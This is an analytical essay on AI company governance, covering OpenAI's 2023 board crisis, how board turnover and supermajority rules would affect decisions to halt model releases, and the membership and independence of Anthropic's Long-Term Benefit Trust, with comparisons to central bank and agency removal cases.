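Secrecy allowed the directors to complete the vote, but it also meant that nobody outside the board was ready to defend the decision on Friday afternoon. Nadella, Shear and the executives all asked for reasons and did not get satisfactory ones. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" and called the firing "amateur city". The directors had 52 pages of allegations, but publishing them would have been risky because much of the material came from one executive and the directors had not tested it.

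Better reasons might have kept Shear on the directors' side, but they would have made less difference to Murati, since she had supplied many of them. Toner testified that Murati would not tell her team how much her complaints had contributed to the firing. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati's explanation is that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". On either account, the directors gave the most important job in their plan to someone whose support they had not secured, a mistake that a larger board could also have made.

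At least nine in ten employees signed the threat to resign, which made it far stronger than most such threats. They were motivated by money as well as loyalty. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they would have lost that sale if the company collapsed. Yet on Sunday night, when Altman asked whether to send the board a letter from employees, Murati told him it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If she was right, the prospect of mass resignations had not swayed the directors by then.

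Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave easier to carry out and changed what the directors could achieve by keeping to their decision. Without the offer, employees who left would have scattered. Murati was worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind and to Musk. With it, Altman could have rebuilt much of OpenAI inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority. A director who thought Altman unfit to run OpenAI could still prefer his return, under a new board and facing an investigation, to his leading the same researchers at Microsoft without either.

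This explanation fits the record best. Under it, every remaining director had a reason to yield, whatever they thought of Altman, and would have had the same reason on a board of nine or under a two-thirds rule. But it is partly an inference, because Microsoft's offer, the letter and Sutskever's switch all came within about a day, and nobody can say what effect each would have had alone. The employees' threat to leave was also never tested, and Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

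The board's lack of allies may also have led to Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees. In its statement on Friday, Microsoft backed Murati by name. If she had defended the decision to her staff, and the directors had briefed Nadella beforehand, Microsoft would have had less reason to back Altman against the board, and employees might have had nowhere to go together. Of the things that could have changed the outcome, preparation seems to have been the one most within the directors' control, but it was risky. Anyone they told before the vote could have warned Altman, and they needed all four of their votes.

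### A failure to hold firm, or a mistake put right?

The case that the board failed is that it had the legal power to fire its chief executive but could not make the decision last. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. According to Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters that the review also found they had acted in good faith. McCauley believed she had joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors", but an investor helped to overturn its most important decision within five days. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who withholds complete and reliable information. Altman said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

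The case for the reversal rests on how the directors reached their decision. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors expected the firing to ease management problems at OpenAI and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He knew of no effort to interview the witnesses his memo suggested. On this view, employees and Microsoft provided a check on a decision the directors had not properly scrutinised, and reversing that decision served OpenAI's mission better than letting a working company collapse.

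The criticisms of the process are convincing, but they don't show that the reversal corrected an error about Altman. The board agreed to rehire him on 21 November, and the new directors did not hire WilmerHale until 8 December. Nobody had properly investigated the allegations when he returned. The obvious way to repair a hasty decision was to suspend Altman, keep an interim chief executive and finish the inquiry first. Employees' threat to leave may have made that impossible, in which case the board rehired him to keep them, not because anyone had cleared him.

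WilmerHale's later review gives limited support to the decision to rehire Altman. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the settlement that brought him back, and he had thanked both for their help during the crisis, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed Murati's and Sutskever's complaints.

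The departing directors won some concessions because their signatures were still needed to appoint a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs, and the new board commissioned the review. D'Angelo's seat was the longest-lasting of these concessions. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review ended, along with three new directors.

### Would a halted release go the same way?

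A single case can't show how often boards give way, and this one is famous because the board lost. The board had also fired a chief executive whom many employees knew and who was free to lead them elsewhere, and they rallied around him. If a board only delays a model by a month, the chief executive keeps the job, and a threat by staff to leave is less believable. The staff who found the danger may even side with the board, unlike the executive who had supplied much of the evidence in 2023.

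In other ways a halt could be harder to defend. The chief executive would still control the company's messages to staff and investors. The cost of a halt would also be easier to estimate in dollars than the cost of losing a leader. And the difficulty of sharing evidence, which hurt the directors most in 2023, would remain if the evidence came from a few employees in confidence. The board would have to show enough of it to persuade the people who must carry out the halt, without exposing a source or publishing details that make the model more dangerous.

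## How does turnover change what a board decides?

Replacing one member can change none of a board's future decisions or most of the close ones, depending on where the old and new members stand relative to their colleagues.

### When one new member matters

Suppose each of five members has a threshold, the chance of serious harm at which they would vote to halt a model. A's threshold is 2 percent, B's is 5, C's is 10, D's is 20 and E's is 40. Under majority rule, the board halts a model once the chance of serious harm reaches 10 percent, because C, the median member, then joins A and B. If a halt needs four votes, the board waits until the chance reaches D's threshold of 20 percent.

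| Change | Halts at, majority rule | Halts at, four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| A leaves, newcomer's threshold is 8% | 10% | 20% |
| A leaves, newcomer's threshold is 15% | 15% | 20% |
| A leaves, newcomer's threshold is 30% | 20% | 30% |
| C leaves, newcomer's threshold is 50% | 20% | 40% |
| E leaves, newcomer's threshold is 12% | 10% | 12% |
| E leaves, newcomer's threshold is 1% | 5% | 10% |

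Losing A, the most cautious member, makes no difference under majority rule if the newcomer is still more cautious than C. The median moves only if C leaves, or if the newcomer is on the other side of C from the person who left. It can't move past B or D, so a single replacement keeps the board's threshold between 5 and 20 percent. Two replacements at once can move it much further. If A and B both leave and their successors are bolder than E, E becomes the median member and the threshold rises to 40 percent.

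Adding a member works differently from replacing one, and the effect depends on whether the board must vote to halt a release or to approve it. OpenAI's safety committee seems to have grown from four members to five when Paul Christiano joined. Suppose the first four had risk thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, and the newcomer's is 2 percent. A majority is three votes with either four or five members. If the committee has to vote for a halt, the newcomer can supply one of the three votes, so the committee's threshold falls from 20 to 10 percent. If it has to approve each release, its threshold stays at 10 percent, because three of the original members can still approve any model below that level.

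Real members can't always be ranked from strictest to most lenient, because someone may be strict about biological weapons and relaxed about hacking. The median member then depends on which model the board is reviewing, and so does the effect of a departure.

### How long a majority lasts

Turnover can also undo a decision that a board has already made. Suppose each member of a five-person board has a 30 percent chance of leaving within a year, departures are independent, those who stay don't change their minds, and a halt needs three votes to continue. If the board voted three to two for the halt, there is a 34 percent chance (0.7³) that all three supporters will still be on the board after a year. If the vote was unanimous, there is an 84 percent chance that at least three of the five will remain.

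These figures assume the worst about successors, namely that every one of them opposes the halt. The next table relaxes this assumption.

| Original vote | Halt has a majority after a year if every successor opposes it | The same, if each successor is equally likely to support or oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 34% | 71% |
| 4–1 | 65% | 91% |
| 5–0 | 84% | 97% |

A halt would keep its majority through any amount of turnover if successors always agreed with the people they replaced, so who picks the successors matters at least as much as how often members leave. If three members must vote to renew the halt, an empty seat hurts it as much as a successor who opposes it. If lifting the halt takes three votes, empty seats don't threaten it, because the two original opponents can't lift it alone.

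Turnover is unlikely to undo a one-month halt. At the same departure rate, all three supporters of a three-to-two decision are still on the board a month later 91 percent of the time. Turnover is a greater threat to standing policies, such as a rule against publishing the weights of a certain kind of model. Under the worst assumption about successors, a three-to-two policy still has its majority after two years only 12 percent of the time, and a unanimous policy 48 percent of the time.

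Departures also tend to cluster, which the calculation ignores. OpenAI, for example, lost three directors in 2023, which left Sam Altman's opponents with a majority.

### Anthropic's trustees since 2023

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has lost trustees at a rate slightly above 30 percent a year. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's announcement of the trust. Of those five, only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, remains.

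| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson | | 5 |
| December 2023 | | Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | | Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
| August 2026 | | Cuéllar | 3 |
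| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | | 4 |
| Early December 2026 | No known change | No known change | 4 |

Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, left the trust to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The trust added no one until 18 months after Matheny left. Anthropic (2026) announced both that Cuéllar had joined and that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", a net loss of one member.

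The trust has had five members for only about three of its first 38 months. Since September 2023, five trustees have left in roughly 11 years of combined service, which implies about a 35 percent chance that a given trustee leaves within a year. Five departures are too few for a precise estimate, but the invented figure of 30 percent was close to this one.

Turnover has also changed what the trustees know. Anthropic's prospectus still describes a body with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, and none of the four people appointed since has made a career in that field. Fontaine's career is in national security, Bernanke is an economist, Stubbs is a physicist, and Cuéllar is a lawyer who helped lead California's working group on frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes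 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. This mix of backgrounds may suit a group whose main job is to choose directors, but it makes the trustees rely more on others to tell them whether a director has judged a model well.

Most of the trustees Anthropic's board chose in 2023 left before the trust had its full power. Morley and colleagues described that power as starting gradually, with the trustees at first electing one of five directors. Zinner dates the right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026, just after the trustees Bahl and Robinson left.

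Former trustees continue to influence the board through the directors they chose, unless new trustees replace those directors. Bahl and Robinson helped choose Reed Hastings, who was still Anthropic's lead independent director nine months after they had left. The trust may also have less choice than it seems, because in October 2026 loops pointed to an unpublished voting agreement that might commit it to appoint directors in certain ways, which would further reduce the effect of replacing a trustee.

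### One-year terms

Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to Zinner. Shah has served for more than three years, presumably only because his colleagues renewed his term each time. To serve six years, a trustee needs five renewals. If each carries a 5 percent risk of refusal, the chance of getting all five is 77 percent. A trustee with a single six-year term would not face this risk and could take an unpopular position in the first month without thinking about the next vote.

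Trustees depend on their fellow trustees more than on the company to keep their posts, and they lose little money if they leave, since Anthropic pays them only for their time. But because every term ends after a year, outsiders can't tell whether a departing trustee chose to leave or the other trustees refused to renew the term. The announcement about Bahl and Robinson gave no reason for their leaving. Both praised Anthropic's leadership, and nothing suggests a dispute, but the announcement could have read the same way if there had been one.

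One advantage of short terms is that a trust can correct a poor appointment within a year, which matters for a body without a long record to learn from. Long terms don't guarantee continuity. Most governors of the Federal Reserve leave long before their fourteen-year terms end.

### Trustees who choose trustees

Letting sitting trustees pick new ones makes it hard for investors or executives to pack the trust. It also tends to preserve the trustees' existing views, including any mistaken ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that giving five people this much power was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

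Self-selection can also prolong a vacancy. In the example with thresholds, suppose A resigns and the other four choose a successor by majority vote. B and C want someone at least as cautious as C, which would keep C as the median member. D and E want someone at least as bold as D, which would make D the median member. The vote splits two to two, and the seat stays empty unless they agree on someone in between. If B then leaves, D and E can outvote C and fill both seats with people like themselves. D and E therefore gain by stalling if they expect another cautious member to leave soon.

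Nothing suggests that Anthropic's trustees have split this way. But the trust has shrunk to three members three times, and at that size the current majority rule lets two trustees choose a new one. A fallback could remove the temptation to stall. For instance, an outsider the trustees had agreed on in advance could fill any seat they left empty for 90 days.

The trustees must consult the company, and Zinner reports that the board's nominating and governance committee also gets advance notice of appointments. KSL adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee under an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rule that its members be independent. The notice gives an executive time to object in private, though it doesn't give her a veto.

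Cuéllar's departure raises a harder question about independence. He had been a trustee for less than seven months when he agreed to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, 2026). The job seems to have come up quickly, since he had taken over a research centre at Stanford only the month before (Social Science Space, *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role*, 2026). He was one of the three sitting trustees when Bernanke joined in July, so he probably voted on that appointment.

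There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and he gave up his seat when he took the job. But later trustees can see that the company hires from the trust, and any who would like such a job have a reason not to annoy the executives who could offer it. Trustees own no shares so that they have nothing to gain from Anthropic's commercial success, yet a senior post there could be worth far more than a modest shareholding. A rule that former trustees must wait two years before working for the company would solve most of this problem with few drawbacks.

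Stubbs's tie to the company is weaker. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to AI models, including Claude. He left the advisory role less than three weeks before joining the trust, but remained on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

### Do members change once they have the job?

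A new member's early votes can be a poor guide to their later ones. The best evidence comes from the Bank of England, where four of the nine rate-setters are outsiders. The government appoints them for three-year terms and can reappoint each of them once.

In *First Impressions Matter* (2016), Stephen Hansen and Michael McMahon assume that rate-setters want the public to believe they are tough on inflation, because people who expect low inflation ask for smaller pay rises. Nobody knows at first how tough a new member is, so newcomers vote for higher rates than they would otherwise choose. The theory predicts that all members become less tough over time, as their reputations become secure, and that those who care more about jobs and output change the most, because they had been voting further above the rates they preferred. The Bank of England's voting records fit both predictions.

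The second prediction helps to separate reputation from learning. Members might also change their votes because they come to understand the economy better, but it is not obvious why learning should move them all towards lower rates, or move those who care about output furthest.

A new director on an AI board who wants to impress the attorneys general might start out strict and relax later, while one who wants executives to see them as reasonable might start out lenient and become more demanding. If turnover is high, newcomers' efforts to make a good first impression would shape the board's decisions much of the time. Two of Anthropic's four trustees have served for less than six months, and three of OpenAI's roughly eleven Foundation directors joined in July or later.

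Whether a member comes from inside or outside the institution may matter less than expected. In *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policymaking*, Timothy Besley, then an outside member of the Bank of England's committee, Neil Meads and Paolo Surico (2008) estimated how each member of that committee responded to forecasts of inflation and output. Members differed from one another, but being an outsider explained little of the difference. Other studies of the same committee found that outsiders dissented more often, usually in favour of lower rates, and in earlier work Hansen and McMahon found that this gap opened only after about a year. Both sets of findings could hold if outsiders respond to changes in the forecasts much as insiders do, but come to prefer a somewhat lower rate for any given forecast.

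This is a reason not to read too much into labels such as "independent" or "elected by the trust" when they are applied to members of an AI board. It also suggests that an outsider may need a year to start acting like one, and an Anthropic trustee has already come up for renewal by then.

Inexperience can also simply make a board less accurate. Suppose members are right 70 percent of the time once they know the job, but only 60 percent of the time in their first year. If their errors are independent, a majority of five experienced members is right 84 percent of the time. With two new members among the five, the figure falls to 78 percent, about the same as for a board of three experienced members, so in this invented example the newcomers add nothing to the board's accuracy until they have learned the job.

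In *Zombie Board* (2018), Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that company performance first rises and then falls as directors' average time on the board increases. They suggest that directors learn more about the company but also grow too comfortable with its managers. The turning point would probably come sooner on an AI board, since what a director learned about testing models in 2023 is of limited use in 2026.

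### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen call a director *co-opted* if the director joined after the current chief executive took office. In large American companies, boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. They also paid the chief executive more without tying the pay more closely to performance. Co-opted directors seemed to be weak monitors even when they counted as independent under the usual rules. The share of directors who were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive arrived was a better guide to how closely a board watched management than the share of all independent directors.

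A successful chief executive stays longer and so sees more directors join the board, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Coles and colleagues adjusted for time in office, but a chief executive's influence can grow in ways that this adjustment doesn't capture.

Taken literally, the measure makes both AI companies score badly, because almost all their directors joined after the chief executive. Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and of the other Foundation directors, only Adam D'Angelo was there before him. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so no director could have joined before him. But the date a director joined is only a proxy for who chose them. Chief executives ordinarily have a large say in picking directors, but at Anthropic the trust elects four of them. At OpenAI, Altman did not control the settlement that brought in Bret Taylor, but he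 has presumably had a vote on everyone who joined after he returned to the board, including Christiano.

### Staggered terms

Suppose a board of seven has staggered three-year terms, so that two or three seats come up for election each year. An outsider who wins every contest gets at most three seats at the first annual meeting and a majority only at the second. If all seven seats came up every year, the outsider could win a majority at the first meeting.

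Economists and lawyers agree that this delay makes a company harder to take over, but they disagree about whether it is good for stockholders. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, by Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian (2002), examined hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. An effective staggered board, one that a bidder could not easily get around, raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent. It also cost the target's stockholders 8 to 10 percent in returns over the nine months after the bid. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2005) then found lower market values among companies with staggered boards in general. They argue that the delay protects poor managers from the threat of replacement.

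Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017), however, found no evidence in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* that staggered terms harm a company's value. They followed companies over several decades and looked at how each company's value changed when it adopted or dropped staggered terms. Simply comparing companies with one another can mislead, because companies with low values may be the ones that adopt staggered boards to fend off bidders. Values rose with staggered terms at companies that did a lot of research or relied on long commitments from employees, customers or suppliers, perhaps because these groups could trust that a new owner would not abandon the company's plans. Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, found no significant effect on value in either direction.

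Researchers agree that staggered terms slow down anyone trying to replace a board's majority, and this applies to AI boards too. Whether staggered terms raise the share price is little evidence about safety, but Cremers and colleagues' explanation for why they might is more relevant. They argue that staggering makes long-term promises more believable, which is close to what a safety commitment requires. Bebchuk's objection also applies, because staggered terms protect whoever holds the majority and so would make a complacent board as hard to change as a cautious one.

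The delay also gives new members time to learn from old ones. In 2010 Air Products, a maker of industrial gases, tried to buy its rival Airgas, which had a staggered board. Three Air Products candidates won seats on that board in September. After studying Airgas's finances, all three agreed with the existing directors that Air Products' final offer of $70 a share was too low, and the bid failed. In 2015 Airgas agreed to sell to another buyer for $143 a share. Either the evidence or the directors who already knew the company may have persuaded the newcomers.

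Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms once most of its founders have gone and their special voting stock no longer exists. KSL points out that large American companies have mostly moved the other way this century, towards electing every director annually. The timing makes sense because outsiders can't win any seats while the founders hold their special stock. After the founders leave, an investor could win the three seats that the trust does not fill, but not a majority. Staggered terms would therefore matter most if the trust's stock passed to someone who would misuse it. The new holder would have to wait for a second annual meeting to elect a majority, unless it could remove directors before their terms ended.

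Staggered terms would have helped the trust itself much less. Of the five members who have left so far, only Bahl and Robinson left at the end of their terms, and staggering might have kept them from leaving together. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar left because of other jobs. If 30 percent of members leave each year, only 17 percent complete a five-year term, however the charter spaces the end dates. Appointing people like Bernanke, who has already had his most important job and so is unlikely to leave for a bigger one, may do more for continuity than lengthening the terms.

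## What keeps a decision in force once it has been taken?

A board's decision can end in three ways. The members who made it can reverse it, someone with power over board seats can remove them, or someone outside the board can cancel the decision or rewrite the board's rules. A safeguard against one may not prevent the others. In November 2023, no investor could dismiss OpenAI's directors, but the directors reversed their own decision to fire Sam Altman.

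### Making a halt harder to lift than to impose

Suppose the five members from the first example, ranked from A, the most cautious, to E, need three votes to halt a release and four to lift the halt. A, B and C halt a model. Two weeks later a rival launches a similar one, and C decides that further delay is pointless. C, D and E vote to lift the halt. Under majority rule their three votes would have released the model that day, but they are one vote short of four, so the halt stays in force.

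The rule shifts power from C to B. The board needed C's vote to impose the halt, but it needs B's vote to lift it. In *Conclave*, Kwiek found a similar shift in a model of a committee that keeps voting until one of two options has enough support. Requiring a supermajority moves the power to choose from the median voter to more extreme ones.

The timing of lobbying also matters more. If C had changed sides the day before the first vote, the model would have launched, so outsiders do better to lobby before that vote. C may also hesitate to support a halt that only B can end, so a rule meant to make halts harder to reverse can lead the board to order fewer of them.

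A central bank that promises low inflation can briefly raise employment by breaking the promise once employers have set wages. People who foresee this won't believe the promise. To make it believable, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, though not so much that the bank ignores a real crisis.

*Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006) showed that a well-chosen supermajority rule can make a committee of people drawn at random behave like Rogoff's ideal central banker. The rule favours the existing policy, so the policy stays in place when a small temptation sways only some members, but changes when a serious shock sways nearly all of them.

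The same could happen on an AI board. The rival's launch persuaded C, but not B, to vote to lift the halt. If outside testers had instead shown that the model's break-ins came from a fault in the test network, B would probably have voted to lift it too.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Supermajority voting rules*, Dal Bó also found that a simple majority would choose to bind itself in this way. The majority adopts the rule that gives the median member their preferred mix of firmness and flexibility. So C might vote for the four-vote rule in January, knowing that investors will call in June.

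The comparison with central banks is weak because, in Dal Bó's setting, everyone knows in advance which promise the committee will want to break. When C changes sides on an AI board, C may be giving in to pressure or correcting a mistake, and the threshold makes both harder.

### The price of being stuck

Suppose the board reviews a halted model every month. If the model is safe, each member votes to lift the halt 90 percent of the time. If it is dangerous, pressure or a misleading test still leads each member to vote to lift the halt 30 percent of the time. Errors are independent across members and across reviews.

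| Votes needed to lift | Dangerous model released at one review | Dangerous model released within six reviews | Safe model still held after one review | Average wait for a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 66% | 1% | 1.0 months |
| 4 | 3% | 17% | 8% | 1.1 months |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1% | 41% | 1.7 months |

Moving from three votes to four delays the average safe model by two to three days. If a month's delay costs $500 million, this added delay costs about $40 million per wrongly halted model. In return, the chance that a dangerous model is released within six months falls from 66 to 17 percent.

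In practice, a later review is less likely to correct a mistake, because a member who misreads the evidence in June will probably misread it in July. In the extreme case, no member's view changes after the first review, and any model still halted then stays halted permanently. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the board halts 84 percent of the dangerous models and 6 percent of the safe ones, as in the running example. Requiring four votes instead of three to lift a halt then keeps five or six more dangerous models and four more safe ones halted. Requiring five votes instead of four keeps about one more dangerous model and 18 more safe ones halted.

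Requiring four votes therefore looks like a good compromise for a board of five, and unanimity a bad one. This assumes that members are much more willing to release safe models than dangerous ones. If their votes at the review hardly depended on the evidence, a higher threshold would hold back both kinds about equally.

### Halts that expire

A board can also let each halt lapse on a fixed date unless members renew it. On a five-member board where everyone votes, a halt that two members can renew is as hard to end as one that takes four votes to lift, because either halt ends only if at least four members oppose it.

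A standing halt and an expiring one differ when a member is absent. Suppose C has changed sides and A is ill. C, D and E still can't lift a standing halt, because they have three votes and need four. But B alone can't renew an expiring halt, so it lapses. Opponents could also end an expiring halt by staying away and denying the board a quorum.

An expiry date on a halt makes the board review its decision. Without one, little besides the company's lost sales would prompt anyone to notice that a halted model was safe. An expiry date can also win over members who would block an open-ended halt.

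A board could combine a higher vote threshold for lifting a halt with a later requirement to renew it. For the first 30 days, lifting the halt would take four votes. Little new evidence is likely to arrive in that time, so a change of mind is more likely to come from pressure. After that, the halt would lapse unless three members renewed it after seeing new test results. If the board lacked a quorum on the renewal date, the halt would continue until enough members could meet.

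### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

These thresholds give little protection if the same three members can repeal them. If the charter lets a simple majority amend the rules, C, D and E can use a single meeting to lower the threshold for lifting a halt from four votes to three and then lift the halt.

Barbera and Jackson (2000; journal version 2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, studied which voting rules can last. Voters in their model differ in how often they expect to want change, so they prefer different thresholds for approving it. A rule is *self-stable* if no other rule would defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. They showed that some groups have no self-stable rule.

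A group can set one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. Barbera and Jackson call this pair a constitution, and prove that every group has at least one that is self-stable, meaning that the group would not vote to change it. They warn against using the same threshold for both purposes, because many groups have no self-stable constitution of that kind.

If amending the rules of the five-member board also takes four votes, C, D and E need B's vote to change the rule as well as to lift the halt. The charter could also provide that an amendment never applies to a halt already in force. Similarly, under the United States Constitution, a change to congressional pay takes effect only after the next election.

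However, a committee can't fully protect its own rules if a parent board writes its charter, as is normal in companies. The parent board's threshold then matters more than the committee's.

### Removing a member: Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

Someone who can't persuade the majority on a board can try to replace some of its members. Federal Reserve governors may serve out their terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". On 25 August 2025 Donald Trump told one of them, Lisa Cook, that he was removing her. He cited allegations that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her primary residence to get cheaper mortgages.

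Cook denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor has charged her. She calls the allegation a pretext for punishing her for resisting pressure over interest rates. Replacing her could give Trump's appointees a majority on the seven-member board of governors (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*).

A district judge ruled in September 2025 that Cook could stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that judges can review a president's claim to have cause for removing a governor, and that the governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing.

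The Court held that the threshold for "cause" must be "substantial" and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, but it did not fully define the term. It found the government's definition, which covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability or fitness, too lenient, and Cook's, roughly inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility, too strict. The Court did not decide whether Trump has cause to remove Cook.

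A footnote in the ruling left Trump free to try again to remove Cook if he gave proper notice. In October he set up a committee of inquiry (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary, and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whom he appointed to lead it. On 17 November Cook's lawyer said she would not attend the committee's hearing and called it a façade for a decision already made (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). The White House has set the hearing for 14 December and threatened to go ahead without her (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026)). Both sides have asked the judge to pause the lawsuit in the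 meantime.

So far, the order keeping Cook in office has mattered more than the meaning of "cause". The Fed held ten scheduled rate-setting meetings between the attempted dismissal and mid-November 2026, including one in October at which Cook dissented. The government had argued that any remedy, probably back pay, should wait until the end of the case. If the courts had agreed, Cook might have won years later without voting at any of those meetings.

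### Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had similar legal protection but lost her seat. On the day of the Cook ruling, the Court held 6–3 that presidents can dismiss the commission's members without giving a reason. The majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and that anyone who exercises such power must answer to the president. The Fed kept its protection because the majority saw it as a successor to the country's early national banks.

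The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other agencies at will. The same would almost certainly be true of a federal board with power to halt AI releases, because it would bind private companies and has no founding-era counterpart. The ruling concerns presidential power, so it does not apply to a state body like the one proposed in California's SB 1047, or to the trustees and directors of a private company.

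Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. On a commission where the president's party holds a bare majority of seats, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other side. But the president could then dismiss every member from that side. The agency would be unable to act if the rule counted all seats, while the remaining members could act alone if it counted only sitting members. If launches went ahead by default, an agency that couldn't act would suit a president who wanted a model launched.

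Company directors have less protection than Cook. Under Delaware's default rules, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause to remove them unless the charter says otherwise.

A charter could copy the most useful part of Cook's protection by letting a dismissed director keep the seat for 60 days. A one-month halt would then run to its end even if everyone who voted for it were dismissed, because they would still hold their seats. An unfit director would also stay for those 60 days, so the charter would need an exception for offences such as leaking test results.

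### What happens after a dismissal?

*Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu, 2011) compares changes of central bank governor in several dozen countries between 1972 and 2006. Inflation tended to rise when a government removed a governor before the term ended and installed an ally, but not when governors changed in other ways.

High inflation also makes governors more likely to lose their jobs, as Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found in 2008, so cause and effect are hard to separate here. But if bad luck with inflation explained everything, the choice of successor should matter less. The finding about allies suggests that removing a governor changes policy mainly through who is chosen as the replacement.

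In March 2021 the governor of Turkey's central bank, Naci Ağbal, raised the main interest rate from 17 to 19 percent, and President Erdoğan dismissed him within two days. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, kept the rate at 19 percent for six months before starting to cut it. In October Erdoğan dismissed three more members of the rate-setting committee, one of whom had reportedly opposed the first cut. The committee cut the rate by two points a week later, and by December the rate was 14 percent, although inflation had passed 20 percent.

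### Removing everyone at once

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. Members served staggered four-year terms. Kennedy cited conflicts of interest, but he also pointed out that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The staggered terms would have delayed a new majority only if Kennedy had been unable to dismiss members before their terms ended.

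Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements. Seven took part in the first meeting that month and voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that earlier committees had accepted. In December 2025 the new committee voted eight to three to drop the advice, in place since 1991, that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. The new committee could reverse both policies without persuading any member of the old one.

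Google announced an eight-member AI ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before its first meeting. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council had decided nothing, so the case is weak evidence of how Google would treat a body that blocked a product. But the council rested only on the company's announcement, so Google could end it with another.

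### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a firmer basis, because the company's charter gives it a special class of stock with the power to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The main limit on this power applies to one of the four, the "designated" director. When the trust picks someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to a vote of employees. This description of the rule comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article on the October registration statement. According to Zinner, the final prospectus still requires an extra approval for one of the four seats.

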